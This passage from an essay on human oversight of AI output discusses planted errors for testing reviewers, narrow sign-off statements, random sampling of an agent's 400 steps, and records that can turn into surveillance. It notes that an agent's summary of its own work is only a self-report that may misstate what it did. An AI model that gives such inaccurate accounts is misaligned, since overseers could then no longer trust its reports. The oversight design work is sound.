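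Reviewers could pass the test by flagging nearly everything, so the hospital must also count how often they "correct" sound drafts. Reviewers may also learn what planted errors look like and search for those instead of reading. The hospital needs a reliable way to keep planted errors that a doctor misses from reaching patients. Besides measuring checking, the method may improve it, as payment and immediate feedback did in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but nobody knows whether the improvement would last for years in a clinic.

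### Narrower statements

An organisation can replace "I reviewed this report" with a statement that is easier to get right, such as "I compared these five figures with the source". A colleague can repeat that comparison in a few minutes, and readers can tell that the statement doesn't cover the report's other figures.

Narrower statements may fit what reviewers have time to do. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases. Someone who did that could honestly sign "I regraded the borderline answers" but not "I checked the grading".

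No study seems to have tested whether narrower statements are more accurate. In the closest one, *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) asked 31 academic authors to describe their AI use both in their own words and with a form that asked about specific kinds of use. The statements from the form were 127 characters longer on average and covered more of the expected points, and authors did not feel less comfortable with them. But Ahmetoglu and colleagues did not check the statements against logs, so the extra detail could be wrong. A better test would randomly assign reviewers to sign a broad or a narrow statement about drafts with planted errors, then check the statements and the missed errors against a recording of the session.

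A specific statement fails if people misread or forget it, as the North Carolina lawyer did with his certificate. People can come to tick boxes as automatically as templates filled emergency physicians' notes with examinations nobody could confirm. It is safer to ask for something people can produce only by doing the work, such as the page number where each figure appears. In 2025, Judge Wingate began requiring printed copies of cited cases, which serve the same purpose.

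Reviewers may also check only what the statement lists. A doctor who has to confirm each dose may stop asking whether the diagnosis makes sense. The list should therefore change to reflect the errors auditors find, and someone still has to accept responsibility for the whole document.

### Work that agents do before anyone looks

Most of these methods assume that a person sees the AI's output one piece at a time. Agents can now work for hours, choosing sources, discarding data and rewriting files before anyone looks at the result. A reviewer who never saw those choices has no memory of them, accurate or not, and can't say what they would have chosen instead. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to get worse at remembering whether they or the AI did the work when the AI makes such decisions itself, but they have not tested this.

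Suppose an agent takes 400 steps to produce a market report and the reviewer has 30 minutes. Checking every step would leave 4.5 seconds for each. The reviewer could instead spend a minute on each of 30 randomly chosen steps. If all 30 look sound, and the reviewer would notice any error they saw, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of the 400 steps contain an error. If they catch only 65% of errors, the limit rises to about 15%, or some 60 steps. Even a clean sample therefore supports only a modest claim, since one bad step can ruin a report.

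The reviewer could truthfully sign a statement like "I set the task and chose the data. I examined 30 of the agent's 400 steps, selected at random, and found no errors. I recalculated the totals in the final table. I did not check the remaining steps." They could also accept responsibility for the report. They could not truthfully say that they had reviewed the agent's work as a whole, or that they would have reached the same conclusions.

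Sampling should not replace checks on the steps that matter most. An agent can stop and wait for approval before it deletes data, sends a message or picks the method of analysis, and the log can record what the person saw when they approved. With too many such stops, people would again click approve automatically.

An agent's summary of its own work is not an independent record. In Reactant, the agent reports which words it added, deleted or changed, and the software checks that these edits turn the old text into the new one. The software does not check whether the agent understood the request or whether the new text is correct. A summary without even the check on edits is also just a self-report by the AI.

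No single person can vouch for everything, so it makes sense to divide the attestation among several people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between people who oversee individual outputs, people who monitor the system's performance across many tasks, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. The reviewer of the market report could sign for the steps they examined, and an engineer could sign for the agent's measured error rate on similar tasks. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when the people responsible lack the power to prevent harm. Splitting the sign-off could strengthen that illusion if each signer assumes that another has done the checking, as several of the lawyers with shared filings seem to have assumed.

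### Surveillance and false assurance

Detailed records of how people work can also be used to watch them. Humanly logs typing, copying, pasting and every time the writer leaves its window. Paid test users who only read its certificates were more positive about the evidence (4.4 on a five-point scale) than those who had to write under observation (3.7), some of whom felt uneasy. One writer in the HaLLMark study feared that readers would nitpick a fully transparent text, and another did not want anyone to reduce their work to a percentage. The prototype's developers worried that publishers might use such tools to police writers.

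Professionals have other reasons to worry about keeping these records. A doctor's prompts contain patients' details, and a lawyer's may reveal a client's strategy. A saved first judgment could also help a patient sue a doctor who was right at first but then accepted the AI's wrong answer. That may be fair to the patient, but doctors who expect such lawsuits may enter vague first answers, which would make the record useless.

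An employer can limit the harm by collecting only what each claim requires. To check a claim about a group, it can use random withholding or pooled planted errors without scoring individuals. For individual source claims, the worker could keep the log and disclose the relevant part only in a dispute, with a cryptographic signature to show that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Staff should know what the software records, who can see it and when it will be deleted. Results from 20 planted errors are fine as private feedback but far too imprecise for deciding whom to discipline.

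False assurance is harder to prevent. A manager who sees a signed certificate, a four-minute reading time and a complete list of ticked checks may conclude that the report is sound, even though the reviewer could have missed the main error. Records also change behaviour, because people who know that someone counts their AI text, minutes or edits have a reason to make the numbers look better. Using two kinds of evidence that are hard to fake together helps. A reviewer can easily leave a page open for four minutes without reading it, but would then find it much harder to catch most of the planted errors.
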